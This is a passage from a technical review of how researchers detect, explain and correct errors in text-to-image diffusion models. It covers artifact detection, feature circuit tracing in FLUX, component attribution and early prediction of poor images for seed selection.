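In a diffusion model, a defect can develop over several denoising steps, so researchers have a chance to intervene before the image is finished. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tracked the score, which is the direction and size of the change that the model proposes for each pixel. In regions that became defective, the score changed abruptly and then stalled while the surroundings continued to develop. The paper's method, ASCED, flags these regions and adds fresh noise there so that the remaining steps can redraw them. ASCED works on the model's output and doesn't identify any internal unit. *DIAMOND* (2026) also corrects the generation path, in FLUX, without looking for units.

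Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the detection inside the network in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*. Their method, DUNE, needs no training. In a U-Net, it reads the bottleneck, the deepest layer, where the image grid is smallest. The convolutions before it average out much of the noise, so a sudden change in the bottleneck is more likely to involve the picture's content. In a transformer, DUNE reads a self-attention layer three quarters of the way through the network. Attention also averages out noise. If a position draws equally on 100 others with independent noise, the noise falls to a tenth.

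For every value in the layer, DUNE divides the activation by the current noise level (and reverses its sign) to get $z_t$, and keeps a running average:

$$\bar z_t = 0.7\,\bar z_{t+1} + 0.3\,z_t,\qquad \Delta_t=\log\left|\frac{z_t}{\bar z_{t+1}}\right|.$$

Steps count down, so $\bar z_{t+1}$ is the average up to the previous step. The method flags the 10% of values with the largest $\Delta_t$, but only during the first 40% of the steps, when the overall structure forms. If the average is 1 and the new value is 3, $\Delta_t$ is about 1.1 and the value is a candidate for flagging. A drop from 1 to 0.1 gives −2.3, so the rule detects sudden increases but not sudden drops.

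The rule also flags 10% of the values in every image, even flawless ones, because it ranks values within an image and doesn't predict whether the image will turn out badly. In one clean example, the flagged values were spread evenly over the picture instead of clustering.

DUNE corrects flagged values differently in U-Nets and transformers. In a U-Net, it multiplies each flagged value by the size of its channel's average and by a constant. With the constant for SDXL, 0.3, a value of 4 in a channel that averages 0.5 becomes 0.6. In a transformer, it moves the value slightly towards the running average. With the setting for PixArt-Σ, a value of 4 with a running average of 1 becomes 3.85.

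Lim and colleagues measured FID on 5,000 images generated from everyday captions. They also ran HADM, a detector of anatomical faults such as extra fingers and distorted joints, on 5,000 images of people. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Type | FID before | FID after | HADM before | HADM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | U-Net | 18.86 | 18.75 | 0.227 | 0.074 |
| LCM | U-Net | 22.53 | 22.41 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
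| Kandinsky 3 | U-Net | 21.36 | 20.76 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| PixArt-Σ | Transformer | 28.75 | 27.80 | 0.316 | 0.254 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Transformer | 30.82 | 30.67 | 0.294 | 0.283 |

Anatomical faults fell by about two thirds in the U-Nets, by a fifth in PixArt-Σ and by only 4% in Hunyuan-DiT. The transformers received a much weaker correction, which may partly explain their smaller reductions. FID hardly changed on most models, which suggests that the correction did little damage.

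The researchers compared DUNE with three other methods that need no training. On SDXL, FreeU, which rescales whole components of the U-Net, raised FID to 31.22 and the HADM score to 0.351. ASCED left the HADM score at 0.227 and raised FID to 22.07. PAG, which steers away from a version of the model with disturbed attention, lowered the HADM score slightly, to 0.210, but raised FID to 21.72. On both transformers, ASCED produced pure noise. In a separate survey on four older generators of faces, bedrooms and churches, 50 volunteers preferred DUNE in 83% to 93% of their choices.

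The evidence that DUNE flags the right values is weaker than the evidence that it helps. When Lim and colleagues suppressed a random 10% of the bottleneck in SDXL, FID was 18.92, compared with 18.75 with the detector and 18.86 with no correction. These differences are tiny. The large gain was in anatomical faults, but the random-mask comparison uses FID, so it doesn't show how much of that gain would have come from any suppression of the bottleneck. The choice of layer also matters. Lim and colleagues tried five depths in PixArt-Σ, and only the one they adopted improved on the uncorrected model.

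The values DUNE flags change with the image and the step, so the method traces a defect to a place and time inside the network. It doesn't produce a list of faulty units like the one for the GAN, and an engineer could not repair the model permanently by deleting the flagged values.

### Large activations often do necessary work

Diffusion transformers have a few fixed channels whose values are far larger than the rest at every position in every image. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) identifies these as channels 154 and 1446 in FLUX. It reports that their values vary little across the image and concludes that they hold little local information. For this reason, they might look like good candidates for ablation.

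Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, disrupted these channels in a single layer and found the opposite. Texture, eyes and hair deteriorated, while the objects and layout stayed the same. Two automatic judges of visual quality rated the disrupted images above the originals in only 3% and 8% of comparisons. In a follow-up, *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Gan, Zhao and colleagues disrupted the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels and saw almost no effect.

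Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, zeroed the largest channels at every layer and every step in five models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Image quality and the match to the prompt both collapsed, while zeroing an equal number of the smallest channels had little effect. Gan and colleagues had found the match to the prompt nearly unchanged. The results probably differ largely because Gan and colleagues zeroed channels in only one layer.

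Gan and colleagues turned the damage into a repair. At each step they compute the normal output $D$ and a second output $D^-$ with the large channels suppressed, then push the image away from the version that lacks detail:

$$\hat D = D + w\,(D-D^-).$$

Here $w$ sets the strength. Suppressing the channels only in a chosen region sharpens that region and leaves most of the picture unchanged. Gan and colleagues report that on SD3.5 without classifier-free guidance, an automatic aesthetic score rose from 5.94 to 6.16. A prompt-agreement score also rose, from 70.09 to 83.66, so the method seems to change more than fine detail.

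Unusually large values can also occur at particular image positions, across many channels. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such outliers in a generator that works on the features of a pretrained image-recognition network. Leaving the most extreme 0.1% of positions out of the training objective made FID slightly worse, from 5.89 to 6.06. Adding registers (spare tokens that represent no part of the image) to both networks improved FID to 4.58. Wu and colleagues infer that the outliers are a symptom of damaged local information. Adding registers to the recognition network alone brought FID to 4.63, so most of the fault lay in the features the generator received, not in its own units.

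The diagnosis is still disputed. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) found no consistent outliers among image positions in diffusion transformers. Registers still improved FID from 7.39 to 5.30 in a model that works directly on pixels. But they worsened it from 6.58 to 7.48 in a model that works on recognition features, the setting in which Wu and colleagues had found them helpful.

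## Can units explain why a generator gets a prompt wrong?

An image can be free of visual defects and still not show what the prompt asked for. *FineGRAIN* (2025), which evaluates such errors, lists wrong counts, colours attached to the wrong object, and misplaced shapes and textures. These errors become much more common as prompts get longer. In tests by Baek and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.81 out of 1 on prompts naming two objects and 0.18 on prompts naming six.

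To explain an error of this kind, researchers need to find both a unit that is active on the wrong colour and what activated it. Circuit tracing, a method from research on language models, looks for the earlier features that feed into a chosen one. Mazur and colleagues adapted it to diffusion transformers in June 2026, working mainly on FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that takes four denoising steps. In their first abstract, they called the resulting interventions substantially more precise and effective than standard steering with SAE features. In their October revision, they make narrower claims, based on 4,099 images that annotators labelled without knowing what had been done to each one.

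### Building an attribution graph

The obstacle to tracing influence is the MLP in each transformer block. SAEs can identify features before and after an MLP, but any link between the two sets runs through the MLP's nonlinear computation, so researchers would have to estimate it afresh for every input. A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the MLP. From the MLP's input $x$ it computes

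$$z=\text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training brings $\hat y$ close to the MLP's real output and penalises activity in $z$, which keeps most features at zero. As in an SAE, each active feature adds its own fixed direction to the output.

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one each for the image and text streams in the first 16 of FLUX's 19 double-stream blocks. Each has 49,152 features, of which 23 to 605 are active at one position on average, depending on the block and stream. The transcoders also receive the denoising step as an input. This input made little difference in the image stream, but without it the error of one text transcoder roughly doubled.

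With all 32 transcoders in place, FLUX still produced the same layout, objects and style, but fine details changed. The cosine similarity between the original and altered latent images averaged 0.78, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For tracing, the researchers therefore add back whatever each transcoder missed, as a fixed error term, so that the substitute network reproduces the run they want to explain.

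Next they freeze the other nonlinear parts by recording the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers during one run, then treating them as constants. This makes everything between one feature and the next linear, so doubling a feature's activity doubles its contribution to the next.

This makes it possible to split up the input of any target feature. Let $h^*$ be the number that enters the target's ReLU. Then

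$$h^*=b+\sum_j A_j,\qquad A_j=z_j w_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $z_j$ is the activity of an earlier feature, and $w_j$ is its effect on the target per unit of activity, added up over every path through the frozen network. One backward pass gives all the weights. The sum also includes the error terms and the original inputs, namely the encoded prompt and the noisy image.

Suppose the target is a "red" feature with $b=-2$. A "stop sign" feature with activity 6 and weight 1.5 adds 9, a "white" feature with activity 4 and weight −1 subtracts 4, and the error terms add 1. The total is $-2+9-4+1=4$, so the red feature is active. Without the stop-sign feature, the total would be −5 and the red feature would be inactive.

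The researchers then split the inputs of the most influential sources in the same way, continuing until they have processed 1,000 features. Anything they found but did not process goes into another error term. They then merge the copies of a feature at different image positions. Finally, they prune the graph, keeping the sources that carry 80% of the influence in each stream and then the connections that carry 98%. For targets in the image stream, this reduced a median of 10,356 nodes and 1.4 million connections to 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections. That is still too much to read, so people look at the strongest sources and group those with similar meanings. A graph typically took 40 minutes to compute on one data-centre GPU.

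These graphs describe a frozen copy of the network, so Mazur and colleagues checked them against the original FLUX by ablating individual features and measuring how other features changed. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.68 for target features in the image stream and 0.55 for those in the text stream. The graphs are therefore a fair guide to which influences are large, but not to their exact size. In a separate test, the researchers changed features during generation to see whether any of these influences affects the picture.

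### The white stop sign

When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX usually draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues found a feature in the image stream that is active on red regions of any object. Its graph contains text features for the word "red", related colours such as orange, and things that are usually red.

With the prompt "a white stop sign", the features active on "stop sign" raise the activation of the red feature, while those for "white" lower it. The increase is larger than the decrease, so the red feature turns on. On this account, the requested colour reaches the right part of the network, but its signal is weaker than the association between stop signs and red.

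The diagnosis suggests that suppressing the red feature, together with the text features that drive it, could repair the error. Suppressing a feature here means multiplying its activity by −80, a much stronger intervention than ablation. The researchers first tested this on prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, with 30 random seeds each. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in a minority of images. When they also suppressed three associated text features from the graph, the requested colour appeared in 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each prompt.

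That comparison is between four features and one, and changing more features might help regardless of which ones are chosen. The test described earlier is fairer because every selection rule added three companions to the red feature. It covered eight prompts with 30 seeds each, or 240 images per condition. Of the other selection rules, co-activation, measured over 48 prompts, came closest to matching the graph.

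| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three co-active features | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three features from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph gave the right colour 5.4 points more often than co-activation, a simple count of which features occur together that needs no tracing, but this difference is not statistically significant. The graph also destroyed fewer objects, 33 compared with 52. A single annotator labelled these images, and when a vision-language model judged them instead, the gap in destroyed objects shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

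Nearly all of the graph's damage came from one prompt. The strawberry disappeared from "A blue strawberry on a white plate" with all 30 seeds. Among the other 210 images, only three lost their object, and about 94% showed the requested colour. Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing the association removes the fruit as well. The repair therefore works well on most of these prompts but fails completely on one, which can't be seen from the average of 82.1%.

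The test gave the graph an advantage because the graph's companions had already succeeded on three of the eight prompts. The researchers also did not run any SAE steering method outside their own dictionary, so the June claim of superiority over such methods remains untested.

The diagnosis itself has reasonable support. Adding the three associated text features to the intervention cut the share of objects that stayed red from 43.8% to 4.2%, so features for typically red things can evidently sustain the error. But we can't tell from a push of −80 how much of the red these features supply at their normal strength. Ablating them would test that better.

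### Faults located but not repaired

The other case studies show that diagnosing a fault can still leave it far from repaired. Negation came closest to success. On 16 prompts like "a room without a cat", with five seeds each, the cat was absent from only 8.75% of the images. The text stream does contain the information that something should be missing, since it has a feature that is active on both "empty" and "without", and others for words such as "no" and "abandoned".

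When Mazur and colleagues amplified these features thirtyfold, the number of images without a cat rose only from seven to ten out of 80 (12.5%). When they instead suppressed the text features for the cat, it disappeared from all 80. The features for the cat therefore affect the picture much more than those for its absence. Suppressing the cat features doesn't make the negation work, however, because somebody has to know beforehand which object the prompt excludes. A user who knows this could probably get the same result by leaving out the word "cat".

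Colour leakage occurs when one object takes the colour of another. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blue feature contained a few red text features, with contributions 10 to 100 times smaller than the main ones. If these features cause leakage, strengthening them should turn the cup red. Across 16 prompts with a red and a blue object, amplifying them thirtyfold turned the blue object red in 25% of images and the surroundings red in 62.5%.

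This shows that the red features can cause leakage, but not that they do so in ordinary runs. Amplifying a weak contribution by a factor of 30 can make it as large as the main ones, which may not happen without intervention. A more direct test would be to ablate the red features in images where leakage had already occurred and count how often the right colours returned. Mazur and colleagues also found that the stray features entered the graph only with some seeds, so a fixed list of units to suppress would miss many cases.

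In the counting example, one image feature responded to the presence of several objects. It was about equally active for three and five apples, and five times as active for five apples as for one. The differences between the graphs for three and five apples were in the text stream. The prompt "three apples" mainly activated the feature for "three", while "five apples" activated features for every number from two to eight at once, which looked like a plausible cause of miscounting.

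They then amplified one numeral at a time on 16 prompts that asked for five objects:

| Numeral amplified | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Larger numerals always produced more objects on average, but the average never matched the numeral. Amplifying "five" left the average further from five than it was in the unmodified model. If a blurred signal for "five" were the only problem, strengthening that signal should have helped, so the blur can't be the whole explanation. The averages also don't show how often an image contained exactly five objects, since a model that always drew either three or seven could still average five.

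The hardest case was a bicycle with square wheels. A text feature for roundness became much weaker when the prompt said "square", but the wheels stayed round. Suppressing the roundness feature had no effect, and neither did amplifying text features for angular shapes. Amplifying angular features in the image stream added square outlines around the wheels, which stayed round.

Mazur and colleagues attribute both this failure and the one with negation to correct information in the text stream not reaching the image stream. *ORCA* (2026) gives a related account of errors in binding attributes to objects, arguing that text encoders preserve a prompt's structure, but in a language-shaped form that doesn't align with visual representations. ORCA trains a diffusion transformer to align its internals with those of an image-recognition network, and reports its largest gains on attribute binding, spatial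 relations and prompts with several objects. Those gains are consistent with misalignment but don't show that it caused any particular error.

The square wheels don't fit the idea of a break between the streams very well. If transfer were the only problem, acting directly on the image stream should have solved it. The generator may have no usable way of drawing a square wheel, or the researchers may have picked the wrong features. The case for a break is stronger for negation, because the researchers easily removed the cat once they changed features that do reach the image.

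### What a graph leaves out

A graph explains the input of one feature, at one position and one denoising step, so no graph explains a whole image. A graph from the first step also describes the last step poorly. Across 20 targets, text-stream sources supplied 89.9% of the total attribution at the first of FLUX's four steps and 5.4% at the fourth.

The explanation is incomplete even for a single feature. For targets in the image stream, named features make up on average 46% of the input to be explained. Error terms make up 30% and the original inputs 12%, and the rest is lost to pruning and to thresholds that discard small contributions. For text-stream targets, named features make up 84%. The red feature in the stop-sign case is in the image stream, and a cause that the transcoders failed to capture would appear in its graph only as an unnamed error term.

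Because the graphs hold attention weights fixed, they can miss the cause of errors in prompts with several objects. A graph traces what passes from the word "red" to the cup, but not why the cup attends to that word. If leakage happens because positions on the cup attend to the wrong word, the graph won't show the cause. The graphs also stop before the last three double-stream blocks and the 38 single-stream blocks, although every intervention passes through these blocks before it reaches the image.

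The cases came from an exploratory search of about 2,000 features, not a random sample of FLUX's mistakes, and nobody knows what share of ordinary prompt errors would give a readable graph. Mazur and colleagues did repeat the colour test on two other models, and the graph again did better than co-activation.

### Tracing errors to blocks and components

Other methods score whole parts of the network, covering more of it in less detail. *FairFlow* (2026) traces this work from early studies of where the text encoder and the U-Net store visual attributes, through later searches for a small fraction of layers with strong control over objects or styles, to recent studies that do the same for multimodal transformers.

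Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, look for the blocks through which a named subject enters the picture. An attention weight alone is a poor measure of this, because a large weight on a small vector changes little. They therefore measure the size of what word $j$ actually adds to image position $i$, summed over the attention heads $h$ of the block:

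$$c_{ij}=\Big\lVert\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o\Big\rVert.$$

Here $a$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the word's value vector and $W_o$ is the matrix that writes the head's output. This quantity is averaged over positions, prompts and seeds, and the blocks are then ranked.

Swapping prompts tests the ranking. The model generates "the Batman inside a snow globe", but the highest-ranked blocks receive the text for "a character inside a snow globe". If Batman disappears, those blocks were needed to draw him. In PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer that uses cross-attention, replacing the text in four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks depended more heavily on a few blocks than animals did. In SANA,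 another diffusion transformer, most subjects were concentrated in a narrow group of blocks.

Block rankings are useful for deciding where to retrain a model, which is how Zarei and colleagues use them, but they explain prompt errors only coarsely. A ranking might show the blocks where "stop sign" has the most effect, but it would not show that "stop sign" raises a red feature while "white" lowers it.

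A component can also suppress a concept. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a linear model to predict how removing each component would change the probability of a given object, style or kind of explicit content. It found both positive components, whose removal makes the concept less likely, and negative ones, whose removal makes it more likely. A missing object might therefore be due to suppression as well as a weak signal, and a search for only the components that support the object would miss the suppression.

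*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* uses a language-model readout to score components for any attribute that a person can put into words. The researchers generate two images from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door, and calculate how much each component's output shifts the readout's answer from "red" towards "blue". They scored 1,375 components in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, including attention heads and MLPs.

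To test the scores, they replaced the outputs of the top components in one run with those from the other run at every denoising step. A language model then judged whether the attribute had switched. The table gives the success rate over five attributes. The second row uses scores from a vision-language model that was given a preview of the image instead of the activations.

| How they chose the components | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
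|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout from activations | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |
| Vision-language model on a preview | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| At random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |

Swapping 32 components, about 2% of those scored, was usually enough to switch the attribute. Some of these components matter for every attribute. For example, the MLP in the first block scored highly for every attribute at every step tested, so it explains little about why one particular door is red.

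The method also needs a run that gets the attribute right, because it copies the replacement outputs from that run. Such a run is easy to produce for a red or blue door, but there may be none for a bicycle with square wheels. The method therefore can't be used on prompts that the generator always gets wrong.

### How an extra "the" can move an object

The most complete explanation of a prompt error comes from much smaller models. Wang, Fan and Pan trained diffusion transformers from scratch for *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), using simple scenes with two coloured shapes and prompts such as "red square above blue circle". Some models received each word as a fixed random vector plus its position in the sentence. Others used T5, a pretrained language model whose vector for each word also contains information about the rest of the sentence.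 Both kinds learned the task well.

The models with random vectors have two attention heads that work in sequence. The first attends to the relation word. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top of the image and fades towards the bottom, and its output marks where the first object should go. The second, later head uses that mark to bring in the right shape. Removing the first head's attention to the relation words cut accuracy on spatial relations from 67% to 33%. Removing the second head's attention to the object words cut accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%. No other head had much effect.

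The models with T5 solved the task differently. Hiding the relation word hardly affected accuracy, but hiding the second object's name lowered it by 50% for shapes, colour binding and relations alike. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for that name. To confirm this, the researchers subtracted the part of the vector that represented "lower left" and added a part for another relation. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

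This explains an otherwise puzzling error. When the prompt changed from "red square is above blue circle" to "red square is above the blue circle", relation accuracy fell from 81% to 50% in the largest T5 model but stayed at about 85% in the matching model with random vectors. The T5 model still drew the right objects in the right colours but put them in the wrong places. The extra word slightly changes T5's vector for "circle", and the image model treats the change as information about position. The errors had a consistent direction, as this account would predict. Over a balanced set of prompts, the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second in an image 128 pixels wide, when the average should have been close to zero.

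Wang and colleagues suggest that improving the text encoder may help generators depict spatial relations more than changing the image model would. That is a reasonable inference from these models, though training a language encoder together with the image model, on more varied sentences, might also remove the problem. They did not repair the error by changing a unit.

It is less clear that large generators work the same way. PixArt-Σ, a full-sized pretrained model, was accurate enough to study on only 8 of 30 object pairs. In that model, both the relation word and the object names carried spatial information, and a few heads were strongly associated with it. Small models also differ from one another. In *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang studied a six-layer model that also used T5 and found two early heads that do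 respond to the relation word. Zeroing one of them cut spatial accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) proposes a more direct way to search for such heads in existing models. The method removes one word at a time from a Stable Diffusion prompt, keeps the seed fixed, and scores each head by how much its distribution of attention contributions changes. The score identifies heads that are sensitive to a word, but these may not be the heads that cause the error.

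## Can internal signals predict a poor image before it is finished?

An engineer can stop a failing generation without knowing what made it fail, if a signal predicts the failure early enough. Such a signal would be useful because people and automated systems often generate many images from one prompt, changing only the seed (the number that determines the starting noise), and discard most of them. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* that when prompts named four objects, Stable Diffusion 2 drew all of them in 31% of images. For 80% of these prompts, at least one of 11 seeds gave an image with all four objects.

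Finishing every candidate wastes most of the work. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the cost of stopping early, as a fraction of the cost of finishing all $N$ candidates:

$$\text{cost}=\eta+(1-\eta)\frac{K}{N}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of the denoising steps that every candidate runs, and $K$ is the number of candidates that the system then finishes. If the system starts with ten seeds, checks them after a fifth of the steps and finishes only one, it uses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the compute needed to finish all ten. That saves 72%, but it still takes 2.8 times as much compute as generating a single image.

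### Scattered attention as a warning

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) use attention maps to predict a poor image before it is finished. They looked at the maps in FLUX.1 after five steps. For a prompt about a woman carrying bananas on her hat, the map for each object was already compact, and the finished image contained every object. For a prompt about a child surrounded by building blocks, the map for "building blocks" was scattered across the picture, and the finished image had no blocks.

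Compact attention isn't always a good sign, though. When FLUX drew fewer objects than the prompt specified, attention often collapsed onto a single region, and when it drew too many, attention broke up into several weak spots. Cui and colleagues show examples of these patterns but don't count how often each one precedes a failure.

A small convolutional network, the probe, takes the place of a hand-written rule for scatter. It receives the step number and the attention maps for the prompt's words from ten blocks of the generator, and outputs a predicted quality score $\hat q$. Training reduces $(\hat q-q)^2$, where $q$ is the score that ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences between images, gives the finished image. The training set contained 15,000 captions and the test set 5,000 others.

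The table shows how well the probe predicted ImageReward in runs of 25 steps. The rank correlation is 1 if the probe puts the images in the same order as ImageReward, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random image from the better half of the test set above a random one from the worse half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Step | SDXL, correlation | SDXL, AUC | FLUX.1, correlation | FLUX.1, AUC | Qwen-Image, correlation | Qwen-Image, AUC |
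|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement comes by step 5, where Cui and colleagues normally apply the probe. They mention correlations above 0.8 in their introduction, but the highest in their tables is 0.79. They also chose test images with a wide spread of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than on an ordinary batch.

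The AUC measures how well the probe separates images above and below the median score, not how well it detects failures. Half of the images therefore count as poor even if nothing is wrong with them. The probe is also trained to predict another model's score, so it learns that model's errors. If ImageReward doesn't lower the score for a sixth finger, for example, the probe isn't trained to detect one. Cui and colleagues report 74% agreement with people's preferences in a user study, though their table lists 76% to 84%. Nobody has tested how often the probe flags images that people would reject, or how often it discards good ones.

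### What the predictions gain

Cui and colleagues used the probe in two ways to get better images. For seed selection, they scored ten seeds with the probe after five steps and finished only the image from the highest-scoring seed. For prompt optimisation, they had a language model rewrite prompts with low predicted scores, and used the probe to choose among four versions.

| Model | Method | Image-text similarity (CLIP) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
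|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Random seed, original prompt | 28.31 | 0.71 | 5.13 |
| SDXL | Seed selection | 30.14 | 0.82 | 5.43 |
| SDXL | Prompt optimisation | 30.24 | 0.72 | 5.29 |
| FLUX.1 | Random seed, original prompt | 31.37 | 1.02 | 5.67 |
| FLUX.1 | Seed selection | 31.41 | 1.06 | 5.79 |
| FLUX.1 | Prompt optimisation | 32.85 | 1.10 | 5.79 |

Seed selection took 43 seconds, compared with 147 for finishing all ten images and 15 for generating one. On FLUX.1 it gained very little, even though the probe had a correlation of 0.76. A likely reason is that the correlation covers many captions, some harder than others. A probe could score well by recognising the hard captions without learning to tell apart images from the same caption, which is what choosing a seed requires.

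The gain from prompt optimisation may come more from rewriting the prompts than from the probe. A heavier method based on a language model did as well or slightly better on every measure, and the evaluation did not include a comparison with choosing at random among the rewritten prompts.

The probe also sped up reinforcement learning, in which a generator produces groups of images and training shifts it towards the ones that score well. Cui and colleagues used early predictions to pick informative examples before the images were finished, which raised the share of usable training samples by 40%. PickScore, another learned measure of preference, rose faster and more smoothly during training.

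Guo and colleagues read the activations of a single layer instead of attention maps. They also trained on far more data, 500,000 images per model with five seeds for each caption. On FLUX.1, choosing the best of ten seeds after a fifth of the steps raised ImageReward from about 0.95 to about 1.36. Cui and colleagues, also using ten seeds on FLUX.1 with MS-COCO captions, got roughly a tenth of that gain. The difference may arise because the activations hold more information about the seed than attention maps do, or because the training set was larger.

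Their other figures are harder to accept. They report a correlation of 0.99 with ImageReward and an average score of 1.79 on FLUX.1 when choosing from five seeds. Choosing from ten should do at least as well as choosing from five, so 1.79 doesn't fit with the 1.36 reported for ten.

*Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026) describes a simpler score that needs no training. The method averages the attention that image positions give to the main subject words after 10 of 50 steps, then finishes the three highest-scoring seeds out of ten. On one set of prompts, this raised ImageReward from 0.06 to 0.20 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 1.59 to 1.65 in FLUX.1, and from 1.755 to 1.759 in Hunyuan-DiT. The newer models have less room to improve because their average seed already scores well.

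### Restarting when an object is missing

Betti and colleagues' method, HEaD+, predicts whether each requested object will appear in the image. Such a prediction is easier to check than a general quality score, though the training labels still come from a model, an object detector run on 45,000 finished images.

HEaD+ first uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt. At a chosen generation step, it takes three inputs for each object: its attention map, its name as a text vector, and a preview of the finished picture. A small transformer uses these inputs to classify the object as present or missing. If it classifies every object as present, generation continues. Otherwise, HEaD+ restarts with a new seed.

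The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 2 with 50 steps. The time saved is relative to finishing every attempt until one contains all the objects.

| Step of the check | Missing objects caught | Present objects wrongly flagged | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2% | 9.8% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 56.9% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 64.4% | 6.4% | 30.0% |
| 25 | 77.0% | 6.6% | 14.2% |

An early check saves the most time, even though it misses half of the absent objects, because it detects the rest after only a tenth of the steps.

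One wrongly flagged object is enough to stop a good image, so false alarms become more likely as the number of objects grows. With a 9.8% error rate per object at step 5, a complete image with four objects passes the check with probability $0.902^4\approx0.66$ if the errors are independent, so about a third of these images are lost.

The time savings come from a simulation that treats every object in a failed image as missing. This overstates the savings, because it gives the detector four chances to notice a failure when there may be only one. The simulation also understates them somewhat by counting each false alarm as a full generation, although the run stops at the check. If exactly one of four objects is missing and a false alarm wastes only the steps already run, the saving at step 5 falls from 38% to about 23% with the same error rates.

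By the same calculation, a false alarm, which stops a good image, adds about 81 steps on average. Stopping any image at step 5 saves the remaining 45 steps, but after discarding a good one, the system needs about 126 more to find and finish another. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from nearly two correct stops. The loss is larger for difficult prompts, because good images are rarer and take longer to replace.

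Betti and colleagues also tested whether restarts improve the final images, using prompts that named five objects and allowing up to five restarts. The share of images with at least four of the objects rose from 11.7% to 19.5% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 42.8% to 51.7% in PixArt-α. The detector had been trained only on Stable Diffusion 2.

### Previews compared with internal signals

Much of HEaD+'s accuracy comes from the preview, which is an estimate of the output, not an internal unit. When Betti and colleagues left out the attention maps at step 25, the share of missing objects caught fell from 77.0% to 74.8%, compared with 62.4% when they left out the preview. The attention maps might matter more at step 5, when the preview is still blurred, but Betti and colleagues ran this comparison only at step 25.

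Scoring previews also works without access to internal activations. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) starts with eight seeds and uses ImageReward scores of the previews to keep the best four after a quarter of the steps and the best two at the halfway point. This takes as many denoising steps as finishing four images. People judged that 71.3% of the resulting SDXL images matched their prompts, compared with 68.2% for the best of four finished images and 53.1% for a single attempt. The advantage over the best of four is small for a test on 553 prompts, though the method also did better on two other models. Decoding and scoring the previews added about 10% to the running time.

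If early selection discards the seed that would have turned out best, the user gets a somewhat worse image, whereas a false alarm in HEaD+ makes the system start again. Guimarães and Perona found that this loss of quality shrank as the number of seeds grew. They expect early selection to help less with fine detail, which forms late.

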